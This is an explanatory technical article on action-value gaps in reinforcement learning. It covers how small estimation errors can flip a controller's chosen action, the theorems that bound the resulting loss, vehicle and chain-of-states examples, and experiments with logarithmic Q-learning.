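# Small action-value gaps and the fragility of learned control policies

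## How a controller chooses by action values, and how a small error changes the choice

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to control something, such as a video-game character, a robot arm or a car, by acting and receiving rewards, which are numbers that score the results. Many controllers trained this way choose by *action values*, which are estimates of the long-run reward that will follow each available action. The controller takes the action with the highest estimate. The estimates are never exact, but the best action usually still has the highest one. When two actions are worth nearly the same, however, a small error can make the controller choose the worse one. Most of these mistakes matter little, but in some states the wrong action ends in a collision.

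### One vehicle, three actions

A small vehicle driving along a road can serve as an example. Once a second, it steers left, keeps straight or steers right. Its *state* is everything that affects what happens next: its position on the road, heading, speed and distance to the nearest obstacle. Each second it receives a reward of 1 for full progress along the road, a little less for a detour, or −90 for a crash, which also ends the run. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every state.

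Later rewards count for less than immediate ones. A *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies each reward once for every step of delay. With a discount factor of 0.9, a vehicle that drives perfectly on an open road, making full progress at every step forever, earns a discounted total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

An action value, or Q-value, is the expected discounted total of future rewards if the controller takes a given action now and follows a stated policy from then on. That policy is the best one unless the text names another. Keeping straight on the open road is worth 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10.0. Drifting right for one second, which loses 0.2 in progress, and then driving perfectly is worth 0.8 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.8. Steering left leads onto a rough verge and is worth much less, so the example leaves it out. The *greedy action* is the one with the highest value, here keeping straight.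 Farahmand notes in *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning* that a policy that always takes the greedy action under the correct optimal values is itself optimal. A controller with these values therefore doesn't need to plan ahead, because they already account for future rewards. A policy's *performance loss* is how much worse it does on average than the best policy.

### Where the errors come from

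*When Do Differences Matter?* recounts that Q-learning, the standard method for learning these values, originally kept them in a table with a separate row for each state. If the vehicle's sensors distinguish 100 distances, 50 positions, 40 headings and 20 speeds, the table has four million rows and twelve million entries, and adding another sensor multiplies both numbers. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) discusses this growth under its usual name, the curse of dimensionality.

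The common remedy is *function approximation*, which replaces the table with a formula that has far fewer adjustable numbers, now usually a neural network. A Q-network takes the state as input and outputs one value per action. *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* (Nagarajan, Daley and colleagues, 2026) describes how the deep Q-network, the best-known version, learns. The program stores recent steps, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. It then draws steps at random and moves the network's output for the action taken slightly towards a target, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. An older copy of the network supplies that last value. The target is therefore partly an estimate, and an error about one state can spread to the states that lead to it.

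A second source of error is *distillation*, which is used when a good controller is too large or too slow for the hardware. Engineers train a smaller or simpler controller, the student, to reproduce the larger one or a table of values, the teacher. They have compressed a table for aircraft collision avoidance into neural networks this way. The student matches its teacher only roughly. In both cases, each estimate has an *approximation error*, the difference between the model's value and the correct one.

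### The action gap and the flip condition

The *action gap* of a state is the value of its best action minus the value of its second-best. On the open road, keeping straight is worth 10.0 and drifting right is worth 9.8, so the gap is 0.2. Suppose the network's estimate is 0.15 too low for keeping straight and 0.10 too high for drifting right. The estimates are then 9.85 and 9.90, so the vehicle drifts right, an action worth 0.2 less. This change in the greedy action is an *action flip*, and it happens here even though neither estimate is off by more than 1.5%.

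If every estimate is within ε of the true value, errors can change which action ranks first only when the true gap between the best action and a rival is at most 2ε. This is because the best action's estimate can be too low by at most ε, and the rival's too high by at most ε. In the example, ε is 0.15, so the gap of 0.2 is within the limit of 0.3.

Farahmand proved this for two actions. Kolomeytsev (2026), in *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning*, gives a short proof for any number of actions and also shows that the action the controller picks under such errors has a true value at most 2ε below the best. The proof does not depend on how the errors arose.

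The condition shows where a flip is possible, but many errors within the limit don't cause one. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, write each estimate as the true value plus an error. Another action overtakes the best one when its error exceeds the best action's error by more than the gap, so equal errors don't change the choice. If both estimates on the open road were 3 too high, at 13.0 and 12.8, the network would be wrong by some 30% and the vehicle would still choose the best action. This is one way to understand Farahmand's starting observation that controllers often perform almost optimally while their values are still far from correct.

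When the errors are random, a narrow gap makes a flip more likely and also cheaper. Farahmand, Precup and colleagues (2014), in *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration*, state the trade-off in those terms: with a large gap the wrong choice would hurt, but confusion is less likely. Some arithmetic shows how the two effects combine. Give each of two estimates an independent, bell-shaped error with a standard deviation of 0.1:

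| True gap | Chance of a flip | Cost of a flip | Average cost per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 44% | 0.02 | 0.009 |
| 0.1 | 24% | 0.1 | 0.024 |
| 0.2 | 8% | 0.2 | 0.016 |
| 0.5 | 0.02% | 0.5 | 0.0001 |

The most harmful gaps are about as wide as the typical error. Errors rarely change the chosen action when the gap is wider. When it is narrower, they change the choice often but each change matters little, so by this measure a very small gap is nearly harmless.

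### Gap and spread

The harm from a wrong choice depends on which action replaces the best one. Suppose the road now forks around a pillar. The left branch is the direct way and is worth 10, the right branch is slightly longer and worth 9.9, and driving straight into the pillar is worth −90. The gap is 0.1, smaller than on the open road, but the fork is more dangerous because, although confusing left with right loses only 0.1, driving straight loses 100. This difference between the values of the best and worst actions is the *action spread*.

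The gap therefore measures how easily the greedy action changes, and the spread measures how bad the worst change could be. The two are equal when there are only two actions, but with more actions neither determines the other. This is one reason to be careful about applying intuitions from two-action examples to real controllers.

*Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) discusses the spread in action values as a measure of a state's importance. In a small version of Pac-Man, the states that score high have the character right next to food, where eating it and walking away differ most in value. In *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015) note that in the racing game Enduro, the choice between left and right matters only when a collision is imminent. They trained a network with one part that estimates the value of the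 state and another that estimates the differences between actions. The second part responded strongly to the image only when there was a car immediately ahead.

A *critical state* is one in which some available action would make a severe failure much more likely. The fork is a critical state, unlike the open road. *Where Small Mistakes Matter* (Ciftci, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower definition for robots that imitate an expert. It calls a state critical if some small deviation from the expert's action badly worsens the outcome, and forgiving otherwise. When a robot picks up a hammer, the critical moment comes just before the grasp, while the gripper lines up over the handle and little seems to be happening. The definition deliberately excludes large errors because a trained imitator mostly makes small ones. A vehicle with three fixed actions can't take a slightly wrong action,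 so the first, wider definition fits it better.

### True gap and estimated gap

The gaps so far have been *true gaps*, computed from correct optimal values, which in practice are known only for small problems. For a trained network, a researcher can compute the *estimated gap*, the difference between its two highest outputs. The two gaps can differ in both size and the action they favour. On the open road, the true gap was 0.2 in favour of keeping straight, while the estimated gap was 0.05 in favour of drifting right.

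If every action-value estimate is within ε of the true value, the true and estimated gaps differ by at most 2ε. So if the estimated gap exceeds 2ε, the greedy action is certainly the right one. But applying this test requires knowing ε. Without a bound on the error, even a wide estimated gap doesn't guarantee that the greedy action is right, because the network's estimates may be wrong by more than the gap suggests.

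Multiplying every reward by ten makes every gap ten times larger without changing the best policy. A gap is therefore small or large only relative to the errors in the estimated action values.

Estimated gaps can be tiny relative to the action values. After training on the submarine game Seaquest, Wang and colleagues found an average estimated gap of about 0.04, against an average state value of about 15. Lowering the higher estimate and raising the lower one by just over 0.02 each, around 0.14% of the state's value, would reverse the order of a typical pair of actions. They warn that small amounts of noise in the updates can reorder the actions and make the policy switch abruptly. Chen and colleagues add that a switch during training also changes which experience the controller collects next, so the noise affects later learning too.

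In control problems, action gaps shrink as the controller decides more often, because each decision matters less. *Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization* (2019) proves that the effect of a single action on its value shrinks in proportion to the time step, while the value of the state does not. In the limit of continuous time, all actions in a state have the same value, so their values can no longer rank them. If the vehicle decided ten times a second, with rewards and discounting adjusted to match, the open road would still have a value of about 9.5, but a drift lasting a tenth of a second would lower it by 0.02 instead of 0.2. An accuracy of 1.5%, already too coarse for the old gap, would be far too coarse for the new one. *Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists robotics and autonomous driving among the fields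 where this problem arises.

The spread is even harder to estimate than the gap, because it depends on the value of the worst action. Ciftci and colleagues object to measures that use the values of all actions, because such measures need accurate estimates everywhere. A competent vehicle rarely drives at pillars, so it gathers little experience of what happens when it does, and it may have the least data for the estimate that matters most for safety.

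### Why small gaps should not cause crashes

If every estimate at the fork is within 0.15 of the truth, the vehicle may take the right branch by mistake, which is 0.1 worse than the best action. It cannot drive straight, because an action 100 points below the best can be chosen only if some estimate is off by at least 50. Small errors therefore lose little value when they change the choice between nearly equal actions. This leaves open how small gaps can lead to severe failures.

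Repetition is one way a small error could cause a large loss. The gap measures the loss from a single wrong action followed by perfect behaviour, but a network with a fixed error makes the same mistake each time the state returns. A vehicle that always drifts right on the open road earns 0.8 a second forever, which is worth 8.0, a loss of ten times the gap. *Increasing the Action Gap* (Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2015) describes an imaginary eater who must repeatedly choose whether to have cake that is pleasant now and may do lasting harm. An error as small as the gap can produce the worst possible policy, which is to eat every time. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total loss is about 1.8 times the gap. Theorems bound how far such losses can add up, but in these two examples they look more like steady inefficiency than sudden failure.

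The true gap assumes perfect behaviour afterwards, so it can understate the harm of a wrong choice. The controller and the vehicle form a *closed loop*, in which each action shapes the next input. Suppose the right branch is narrow. It is worth 9.9 to a perfect driver, but only 0.9 + 0.9 × (0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90) = 5.4 to a driver with a 5% chance of hitting the wall in the following second. The true gap at the fork is still 0.1, because it is defined for the best policy, which the vehicle does not follow. But this example does not show how a small error could cause a crash, because hitting the wall is itself a large mistake and needs a large error in some estimate one second later.

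The limit of 2ε holds when every estimate is within ε, but the error reported from training is usually an average. An average error of 0.15 over four million states is compatible with an error of 50 in one of them. If severe failures come from such large errors alone, the small gap at the fork plays no part in them. The gap is part of the cause if small errors there change the controller's choice and lead it into the states where its estimates are worst.

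## What the theorems say about small errors and wrong actions

We need to know exactly where a controller loses reward to work out how much of a failure comes from a small action-value gap and how much from bad estimates at later steps. A short identity shows where the losses occur, and most of the theorems about wrong actions bound its terms.

### An identity for the loss

V⋆(s) is the value of state s under the best policy, and Q⋆(s, a) is the optimal value of action a in that state. The difference V⋆(s) − Q⋆(s, a), called the action's *shortfall* here, is the value a controller loses by taking action a once and acting optimally afterwards. The best action has a shortfall of zero. The second-best action's shortfall is the action gap, and the worst action's shortfall is the action spread.

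Now imagine a perfect driver, a learned controller, and a hybrid that copies the learned controller's action once and then drives perfectly. The hybrid earns less than the perfect driver by exactly the shortfall of the copied action. The hybrid and the learned controller take the same action now, so they collect the same reward and face the same next states, and they differ only in what they earn from there on. If L(s) is the learned controller's total loss from state s, then

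L(s) = shortfall of the chosen action at s + γ × (average of L over the next states),

where γ is the discount factor. Applying the same equation to the next state, and to the one after that, gives

L(s₀) = average of [ d(s₀) + γ d(s₁) + γ² d(s₂) + … ], with d(s) = V⋆(s) − Q⋆(s, chosen action).

A policy's performance loss is therefore the discounted sum of its shortfalls. Each shortfall is measured with the correct optimal values, but the shortfalls are averaged over the states that the learned controller visits, which may differ from those an optimal controller would visit. Farahmand derives this identity at the start of a proof discussed below. *Frequency-Uniform Log-Regret Reinforcement Learning for Diffusions* (2026) states it for a fixed number of steps and traces it to a 2002 lemma by Kakade and Langford.

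The vehicle that always drifts right has a shortfall of 0.2 every second, so its loss is 0.2 × 10 = 2.0. The driver who takes the narrow right branch and then has a 5% chance of hitting the wall has a total loss of 4.6. By the identity, 0.1 of this comes from the choice at the fork and 0.9 × 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 comes from the steering one second later.

### The worst case when every estimate is nearly right

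In the early 1990s, many convergence proofs for this kind of learning assumed a table with an entry for every state. Singh and Yee (1994) showed in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* that replacing the table with an approximation could not let small errors cause arbitrarily bad performance.

For action values, the bound follows from the identity. If every estimate is within ε of the true value, the flip condition limits the shortfall at each step to 2ε, so the discounted shortfalls add up to at most 2ε/(1−γ). With ε = 0.15 and γ = 0.9, the vehicle can lose at most 3.0.

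Singh and Yee's main theorem concerns controllers that estimate the values of states. Such a controller is given the rewards and the probability of each next state, and it scores an action by adding the action's reward to the discounted expected estimate for the next state. Discounting multiplies the error in the estimates by γ, so each shortfall is at most 2γε and the loss is at most 2γε/(1−γ). If the rewards given to the controller are also off by up to α, the bound on the loss becomes (2γε + 2α)/(1−γ).

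The multiplier grows quickly as γ approaches 1. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, puts it at 198 for γ = 0.99. An error of 0.01 can then cost 1.98, and a problem with two states is enough to lose all of it:

- In state A, the controller can stay, which pays nothing, or move to state B, which pays 0.0198.
- In state B, it can only stay, and each step pays 0.0198.

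The best policy moves at once and earns 0.0198 at every step, so both states are worth 0.0198/0.01 = 1.98. Suppose the estimates are 1.99 for A and 1.97 for B, each off by 0.01. Staying then scores 0 + 0.99 × 1.99 = 1.9701, and moving scores 0.0198 + 0.99 × 1.97 = 1.9701. If the controller breaks the tie by staying, it remains in A forever and earns nothing. If the payment is 0.0197 instead, and the estimates are still off by 0.01 in the same directions, staying scores higher than moving, so the controller stays and loses 1.97.

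The estimates in this example are wrong by half a percent, but the controller receives none of the available rewards. *Reinforcement Learning in POMDP's via Direct Gradient Ascent* (Baxter and Bartlett, 2025, an older paper reposted that year) cites such cases as a fundamental limitation of choosing actions by estimated values.

*Action-gap in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2022) treats the worst case as less of a concern. It gives a similar two-state problem, in which staying loses ε per step for a total loss of ε/(1−γ), but notes that the example has to change whenever ε does. A real problem has fixed gaps, so the controller makes no mistakes once the errors fall below half the smallest gap. The worst case therefore arises only if someone picks the problem after seeing the error. This is a fair objection to reading the bound as a forecast, but it has less force for a network of limited size,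 whose errors stop shrinking at some point, in a problem with millions of states and gaps of every width.

In practice ε is unknown, but Singh and Yee bound it using a quantity that a program can compute. If every state's value is updated once, using the exact rewards and transition probabilities, and the largest change is δ, then ε is at most δ/(1−γ). Using this bound on ε puts a second factor of 1/(1−γ) in the bound on the loss. With γ = 0.99, if the update changes no value by more than 0.01, the bounds guarantee only that ε is at most 1 and the loss at most 198.

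### Farahmand's theorem

The worst-case bound charges the controller 2ε at every step, as if every state had a gap just narrow enough to flip. Farahmand replaces that assumption with a condition on how often narrow gaps occur. Let the best policy run for a long time and record the gap at each state it visits. The condition requires constants c > 0 and ζ ≥ 0 such that, for every t > 0,

share of visited states with a gap above 0 and up to t ≤ c × t^ζ.

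A larger ζ means narrow gaps are rarer. With ζ = 1 and c = 1, for example, at most 2% of the states have a nonzero gap of 0.02 or less. Setting ζ = 0 and c = 1 allows any distribution of gaps. Exact ties don't count, because confusing two equally good actions loses no value.

For problems with two actions, the theorem states that if every estimate is within ε,

average loss ≤ C × c × (2ε)^(1+ζ),

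where C is a coverage constant. The proof has three steps. It begins with the loss identity, which sums shortfalls over the states that the learned controller visits. It then replaces those states with the ones that the best policy visits, because the gap condition refers to them, and C is the penalty for the replacement. Finally, it bounds the average shortfall: a flip needs a gap of at most 2ε, such gaps occur in at most c × (2ε)^ζ of the states, and each flip costs at most 2ε. Multiplying the frequency by the cost gives the power 1+ζ.

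With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.01, c = 1, ζ = 1 and the smallest possible C, 1/(1−γ) = 100, flips affect at most 2% of decisions and each reduces value by at most 0.02. The loss is therefore at most 100 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04, while the worst-case bound for the same error is 2.00. Making the estimates ten times more accurate lowers the worst-case bound tenfold and Farahmand's bound a hundredfold.

Farahmand's example is a random walk along a chain of 500 states with γ = 0.95. The program computes the values by repeated sweeps, and after k sweeps the largest error is proportional to γ^k. Earlier theory suggested the same rate for the loss, but the measured loss fell about as fast as γ^(1.85k). At those rates, 100 sweeps shrink the error about 170-fold and the loss about 13,000-fold. Very few states in the chain have gaps near zero, as the explanation requires. The error is a maximum over states but the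 loss is an average, so the loss could still be high from a few starting states.

The theorem also has a version for average errors. If the error is a root-mean-square average and ζ = 1, the loss shrinks as the error to the power 4/3 instead of 2. If it is an average of absolute errors, the power is 1 for every ζ, so the loss no longer shrinks faster when narrow gaps are rare. A second theorem covers methods that compute values in rounds and add a new error in each round. The influence of older errors fades geometrically, and the gap condition also helps in this case.

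The coverage constant C matters most for safety. For each number of steps m, Farahmand divides the probability that a policy is in a given state after m steps by how often the best policy visits that state, and takes the largest ratio over all states. C is the discounted sum of these ratios for the policy that makes the sum largest. If any policy can reach states that the best policy never visits, C is infinite and the theorem guarantees nothing. For example, a perfect driver never has two wheels in a ditch, so the theorem gives no guarantee for a vehicle that a wrong action can put there.

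The restriction to two actions is easier to lift. *Why Agentic Theorem Prover Works* (2026), which studies programs that build mathematical proofs step by step, proves a bound of the same form for any number of actions. It also drops the coverage constant by stating the gap condition for the states that the learned policy visits. But nobody can check this condition before the policy exists, and retraining the policy changes which states the condition refers to.

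*Fast Rates for the Regret of Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) applies such conditions to learning from a fixed dataset. If the estimation errors shrink at some rate as the data grow, the loss shrinks at that rate raised to the power 1+α, where α corresponds to ζ. With α = 1 and errors that shrink as one over the square root of the sample size, a hundred times more data makes the errors ten times smaller and the loss a hundred times smaller.

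### Gap bounds for deep V-learning

Kolomeytsev extends this analysis to deep V-learning, a method for tasks such as steering robots through crowds. A network estimates the values of states, and a predictive model supplies the reward and next state for each candidate action. Training uses a frozen copy of the network to compute targets, while the live network keeps changing and chooses the actions. The scores used to select actions can therefore be wrong because the live network has drifted from the frozen copy or because the predictive model is inaccurate. Kolomeytsev adds the discounted drift and the model's scoring error into one quantity, Λ, which replaces ε in the flip condition.

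If the share of training states with a gap of at most u is no more than a constant times u^α, wrong actions add an error of order Λ^(1+α/p) to a round of training. The number p is between 1 and 2 and depends on how well the training data cover the states that policies can reach. When there is a limit on how under-represented any state can be, p is 1 and the exponent is 1+α. When only a mean-square version of that limit holds, p is 2 and the exponent is 1+α/2, so the rarity of narrow gaps adds half as much to the exponent.

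No better exponent is possible without further assumptions. Kolomeytsev proves this with a family of problems in which the gap takes every value from zero to some maximum and the drift always favours the worse action, so every gap narrower than 2Λ flips. If the gaps are evenly spread, the share of flipped states is proportional to Λ and the average loss per flip is Λ, so the average loss over all states is proportional to Λ².

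Exact ties need more care here than in Farahmand's theorem because the gaps that matter during training are those of the frozen network. That network may assign slightly different values to two actions that are equally good under the correct values. Kolomeytsev's bound therefore has a separate term for the share of states with true ties. In those states, the guarantee shrinks only in proportion to Λ.

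Another construction, with three steps and two actions, shows the effect of a predictive model that stays wrong. The model's predictions of two rewards at one state are off by η, and there are no other errors. This flips a choice between two nearly equal outcomes, which slightly lowers the learned value of that state. The controller therefore avoids the state one step earlier and takes a route that is worse than the best one. More training doesn't remove the loss, which stays at about 2γη, or 0.02 when γ = 0.99 and η = 0.01. In general, scoring errors of up to η in a finished controller add at most 2η to the loss for each discounted step before the run ends, regardless of how the gaps are distributed.

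### The case that small gaps are harmless

These results support a strong argument against worrying much about narrow gaps. Small errors only swap actions of nearly equal value, so a controller could disagree with the best policy in most states and still lose almost nothing. The number of swaps is therefore a poor measure of harm. The losses from swaps also add up only when narrow gaps are common, and where they are rare, the loss falls faster than the error.

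The argument is stronger when actions vary continuously, as when the vehicle chooses a steering angle instead of one of three fixed actions. Other angles lie arbitrarily close to the best one, so the gap is zero everywhere and the controller never picks exactly the right action. But value usually falls off smoothly around the best angle, so reducing the error in the angle tenfold reduces the lost value about a hundredfold. *Taming "data-hungry" reinforcement learning?* (2024) similarly proves that, for sufficiently smooth problems, the loss is at most proportional to the square of the error in the estimates, measured by how far they are from satisfying their own update equation.

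*Fast Convergence of Policy Regret in Learning Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) also finds fast convergence rates, with a matching lower bound, under conditions on the shape of the action-value function and on the estimation error. But if the function is nearly flat around its maximum in a sizeable share of states, the chosen action can remain unstable in those states even when the estimates are uniformly accurate.

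The argument is mathematically sound, but applying it to a real controller requires three assumptions, any of which can fail: that small shortfalls don't accumulate, that the estimates are good in every state the controller reaches, and that the reward function heavily penalizes whatever must not happen.

### Cheap mistakes at many steps

In the two-state problem, no single decision reduces the return by more than 0.0198. The controller still loses all of the available return because its mistake leaves it in the same state, where it repeats the mistake. If its errors varied independently from one step to the next, it would eventually leave that state, but a trained network's errors are fixed.

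The vehicle can get stuck in the same way. Suppose it is stopped at a green light with an open road ahead and decides ten times a second, with rewards and discounting adjusted to match. Driving off is worth 9.54, and waiting another tenth of a second is worth 9.44, because the vehicle can still drive off afterwards. Errors of just over 0.05 in the two estimates, about half a percent, can make waiting look better. The situation is the same a tenth of a second later, so the vehicle waits again, never leaves, and loses the whole 9.54.

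Faster decisions also weaken the guarantee. At one decision per second, an error of 0.15 can cause a loss of at most 3.0. At ten per second, the discount factor per decision rises to 0.9895, and the limit for the same error is 0.3 × 95.4 = 28.6. The limit is higher because the vehicle may now lose 0.3 every tenth of a second instead of every second.

A vehicle that fails to move is easy to notice in testing, but repeated mistakes are harder to detect when each one carries a small risk.

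### A large error in a rare state

Suppose the road occasionally passes through a narrow gate, where driving straight is worth 10 and either turn is worth −90. The true gap is 100, so, as with the pillar at the fork, a turn can look best only if at least one estimate is off by 50 or more. Suppose also that the network has seen very few gates, and its estimates there are off by 60, too low for driving straight and too high for turning. A turn then looks best.

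If gates make up one in a million of the states in the training data, and errors everywhere else are 0.15, the error at the gates raises the root-mean-square training error only from 0.150 to about 0.162. Baxter and Bartlett object to the worst-case bound because it needs the maximum error, while training algorithms typically minimise a mean-square error. They add that in many practical problems the smallest achievable maximum error is too large for the bound to be useful. Here the maximum error is 60 and the bound is 1,200, far more than the vehicle could lose.

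The performance loss is just as uninformative. If the vehicle reaches a gate once every million seconds, the discounted loss on an ordinary stretch of road is about 10 × 0.000001 × 100 = 0.001, or a hundredth of a percent of the value. Yet the vehicle crashes at every gate, or about once every 280 hours of driving.

Narrow gaps can contribute to a failure of this kind by changing how often the vehicle reaches the rare state. In the fork example, the left branch is worth 10 and the right branch 9.9. If there is a gate one second down the right branch, the best policy always goes left. A small error at the fork sends the vehicle right, and a large error at the gate sends it into the wall. The total loss is 0.1 + 0.9 × 100 = 90.1. The identity assigns 0.1 of this to the fork and 90 to the gate, but the vehicle would not have crashed if it had gone left at the fork.

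Farahmand's coverage assumption excludes this situation. The best policy never visits the gate, so the ratio of visits is infinite. Experience gathered from competent drivers also contains no visits to the gate. Theorems can establish that the danger exists, but experiments are needed to measure how often trained networks behave like this.

### A disaster with a low price

Finally, harm can arise without a large error and with very little repetition, because all the bounds measure loss in units of reward. If the rewards penalize a disaster only slightly, a nearly optimal policy can still cause it every time.

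The cake problem of Bellemare and colleagues shows how little a loss bound may guarantee, although they use it to motivate update rules that widen the gap. The eater can abstain, which gives no reward and changes nothing, or eat, which gives a reward of 1 but has a 50% chance of moving the eater permanently to a bad state. For a gap of ε, they set the value of the bad state at −2(1+ε)/γ. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, this is about −2.04, so the loss from ending up there permanently is only about twice the reward for one bite.

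The best policy is never to eat, which has a value of 0. Eating once and never again has a value of 1 + 0.99 × ½ × (−2.04) ≈ −0.01, so the true gap is 0.01. Errors of slightly more than 0.005 in each estimate can make eating look better than not eating. The eater then eats at every opportunity until it reaches the bad state. This policy has a value of −0.01/(1 − 0.99/2) ≈ −0.02.

The flipped policy is excellent by the standard of every theorem above, because it loses only 0.02. But it raises the chance of eventually ending in the bad state from 0 to 1. That chance passes 99.9% after ten bites, and reaching the bad state takes two bites on average. The loss is small because the reward from those bites almost exactly offsets the value lost by entering the bad state.

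The price of the bad state controls the gap, the error needed for a flip, and the loss, as some arithmetic with γ = 0.99 shows:

| Value of the bad state | True gap | Error needed in each estimate | Loss if the eater always eats | Chance of ending in the bad state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2.04 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.02 | 1 |
| −10 | 3.95 | 1.98 | 7.8 | 1 |
| −100 | 48.5 | 24.3 | 96 | 1 |

If the penalty for eating is large, only a gross error could make the controller eat, and it would show up in the loss. A tiny error is enough when the penalty is small, and it barely changes the loss. The values in the first row are the correct optimal values for their rewards, but those rewards poorly describe what the designer wants.

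An action's shortfall can also be small when the action risks a disaster. If a crash reduces the vehicle's value by 100, an action that adds a 0.3% risk of an immediate crash, as passing too close to parked cars might, has a shortfall of only 0.3. Estimates within 0.15 of the truth in every state can't reliably rule it out. A vehicle that took this risk every second would lose about 2.9 in value, just inside the limit of 3.0, and would crash after five and a half minutes on average.

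Delay has the same effect as low probability. With a discount factor of 0.9, a turn that makes a crash certain in 100 seconds has a shortfall of 100 × 0.9^100, or about 0.003. Even if the turn leaves the vehicle in a critical state it can't escape, the gap at the turn is far narrower than the one between two good lanes. Singh and Yee warned in 1994 that in a task whose only aim is to reach a goal, a small enough discount factor makes a policy that never arrives look almost as good as one that takes the best route. They advised choosing rewards and discount factors so that small numerical errors can't make the controller fail at what matters most.

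A designer can make a crash count for more by changing how the controller averages over possible outcomes. A *risk measure* replaces the plain average with a formula that can give bad outcomes extra weight. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) proves that the bound of 2γε/(1−γ) still holds when a general risk measure replaces the average. The guarantee then limits the loss in risk-adjusted value, so a 0.3% chance of a crash can count for much more than 0.3, though the designer still has to decide how much more.

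## Controlled experiments on why estimated values put actions in the wrong order

The theorems bound the harm that errors of a given size can do, but they don't explain why a trained model ranks actions correctly in some states and wrongly in others. Several groups have studied this on small problems, where they can often compute the correct values and change one possible cause at a time.

### A chain of fifty states

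Low discount factors often work badly when a formula or network replaces the table of values. A common explanation is that they make the action gaps too small. In *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019) tested this explanation on a chain of 50 states. In each state the controller tries to step left or right, and sometimes it moves the other way by chance. It receives a reward for leaving the chain at the left end, a penalty for leaving at the right end, and nothing for any other step. Left is the best action in every state, whatever the discount factor.

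The estimates came from *tile coding*, which adds up adjustable numbers that neighbouring states share. With a tile width of 5, changing one number changes the estimates of five neighbouring states. A width of 1 is an ordinary table. The researchers chose the tiles so that every width could represent the correct values exactly, and they updated all states and actions in repeated sweeps, so neither limited capacity nor limited experience could explain a failure. A policy scored 1 if it went left in all 50 states and 0 otherwise.

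The table worked at every discount factor. The wider tiles worked at high discount factors, but below some threshold their performance dropped sharply and was still poor after 100,000 sweeps. This threshold rose with tile width.

Van Seijen and colleagues tested whether small gaps were the cause by multiplying all rewards by 100. This made every gap 100 times wider, but the results barely changed. They then tested whether the gap has to be large relative to the action values by adding extra rewards that raised every value by exactly 100 and left the gaps unchanged. Again, the results barely changed.

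The first result was almost inevitable, because if learning starts from zero, multiplying the rewards by 100 also multiplies the errors by 100. The gaps may therefore still be too small relative to the errors.

### Gaps of very different sizes

The researchers proposed that low discount factors do harm by making the gaps differ too much from state to state. A simplified chain shows how large the differences can be. Suppose that moves never go astray, the left exit pays 1 and the right exit pays nothing. In the state n steps from the left exit, going left is worth γ^(n−1). Stepping right first wastes two moves, so it is worth γ^(n+1), and the gap is γ^(n−1) × (1 − γ²). (In the last state, a step right ends the run with nothing, so the gap there is γ^49.)

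| Discount factor | Gap 1 step from the reward | Gap at 25 steps | Gap at 49 steps | States that errors of 0.001 could flip | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.020 | 0.016 | 0.012 | 0 | 0.23 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.015 | 0.0012 | 5 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.00000004 | 0.000000000000003 | 41 | 4.3 |

The last column gives the *action-gap deviation* κ, which van Seijen and colleagues introduced. It is the standard deviation of the base-10 logarithm of the gap across all states where the gap isn't zero. A κ of 1 means that gaps typically differ from their geometric mean by a factor of about ten.

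They suggest a reason why a high κ causes trouble, but say that it needs further experiments. Training usually minimizes the squared error, which may push the errors towards a similar size everywhere. An error of 0.001 is negligible next to a gap of 0.75 but enormous next to a gap of 0.00000004. If this is right, κ refines the small-gap explanation, because the estimates in one part of the chain determine the size of the errors, and gaps elsewhere are so small that errors of that size can put the actions in the wrong order.

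The chain experiment measures whether the actions are in the right order, not how much discounted value is lost when the order is wrong. That loss can be tiny even when the controller fails completely, which is the situation Singh and Yee warned about. With a discount factor of 0.5, a controller that starts 25 steps from the reward and never collects it loses only 0.00000006 in discounted value.

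### Logarithmic Q-learning

To test their explanation, van Seijen and colleagues needed a method that evens out the gaps without changing the best policy. Taking the logarithm of the values does this when they shrink by a constant factor per step. In the simplified chain with a discount factor of 0.5, the gap between the logarithms of the two values is 2 × ln 2 ≈ 1.39 in every state but the last.

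Their method, *logarithmic Q-learning*, stores f(Q) = c × ln(Q + γ^k) + d instead of the value Q. The small term γ^k keeps the logarithm finite when a value is zero, and it sets the smallest value that the method can still represent well. The constants c and d only scale and shift the result. After each observed step, the program makes three calculations:

1. It converts the stored values for the next state back into ordinary values and computes the usual Q-learning target from them.
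2. It moves the ordinary estimate for the current action a fraction β_reg of the way towards this target.
3. It takes f of the result and moves the stored value a fraction β_log of the way towards it.

The second calculation is needed because averaging logarithms underestimates random returns. If an action returns 1 half the time and 0.01 the other half, its value is 0.505, but averaging the two logarithms and converting back gives 0.1. A small β_reg averages out most of the randomness before the program takes the logarithm. The researchers proved that, when values are stored in a table, the method converges to the correct ones if β_reg shrinks to zero and the product of the two fractions shrinks at the rate that ordinary Q-learning requires.

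Negative numbers have no real logarithms, so the program learns one function for rewards and another for penalties. To choose an action, it converts both back from logarithms and subtracts the penalties from the rewards. Adding a constant to make all values positive is simpler but didn't reduce κ at low discount factors.

On the original chain, logarithmic Q-learning solved the problem at low discount factors with every tile width. This is good evidence for the explanation. One complication is that the method worked even though κ was low for the reward function but not for the penalty function. The researchers argue that avoiding a penalty usually takes only a few steps, so the distant gaps matter less.

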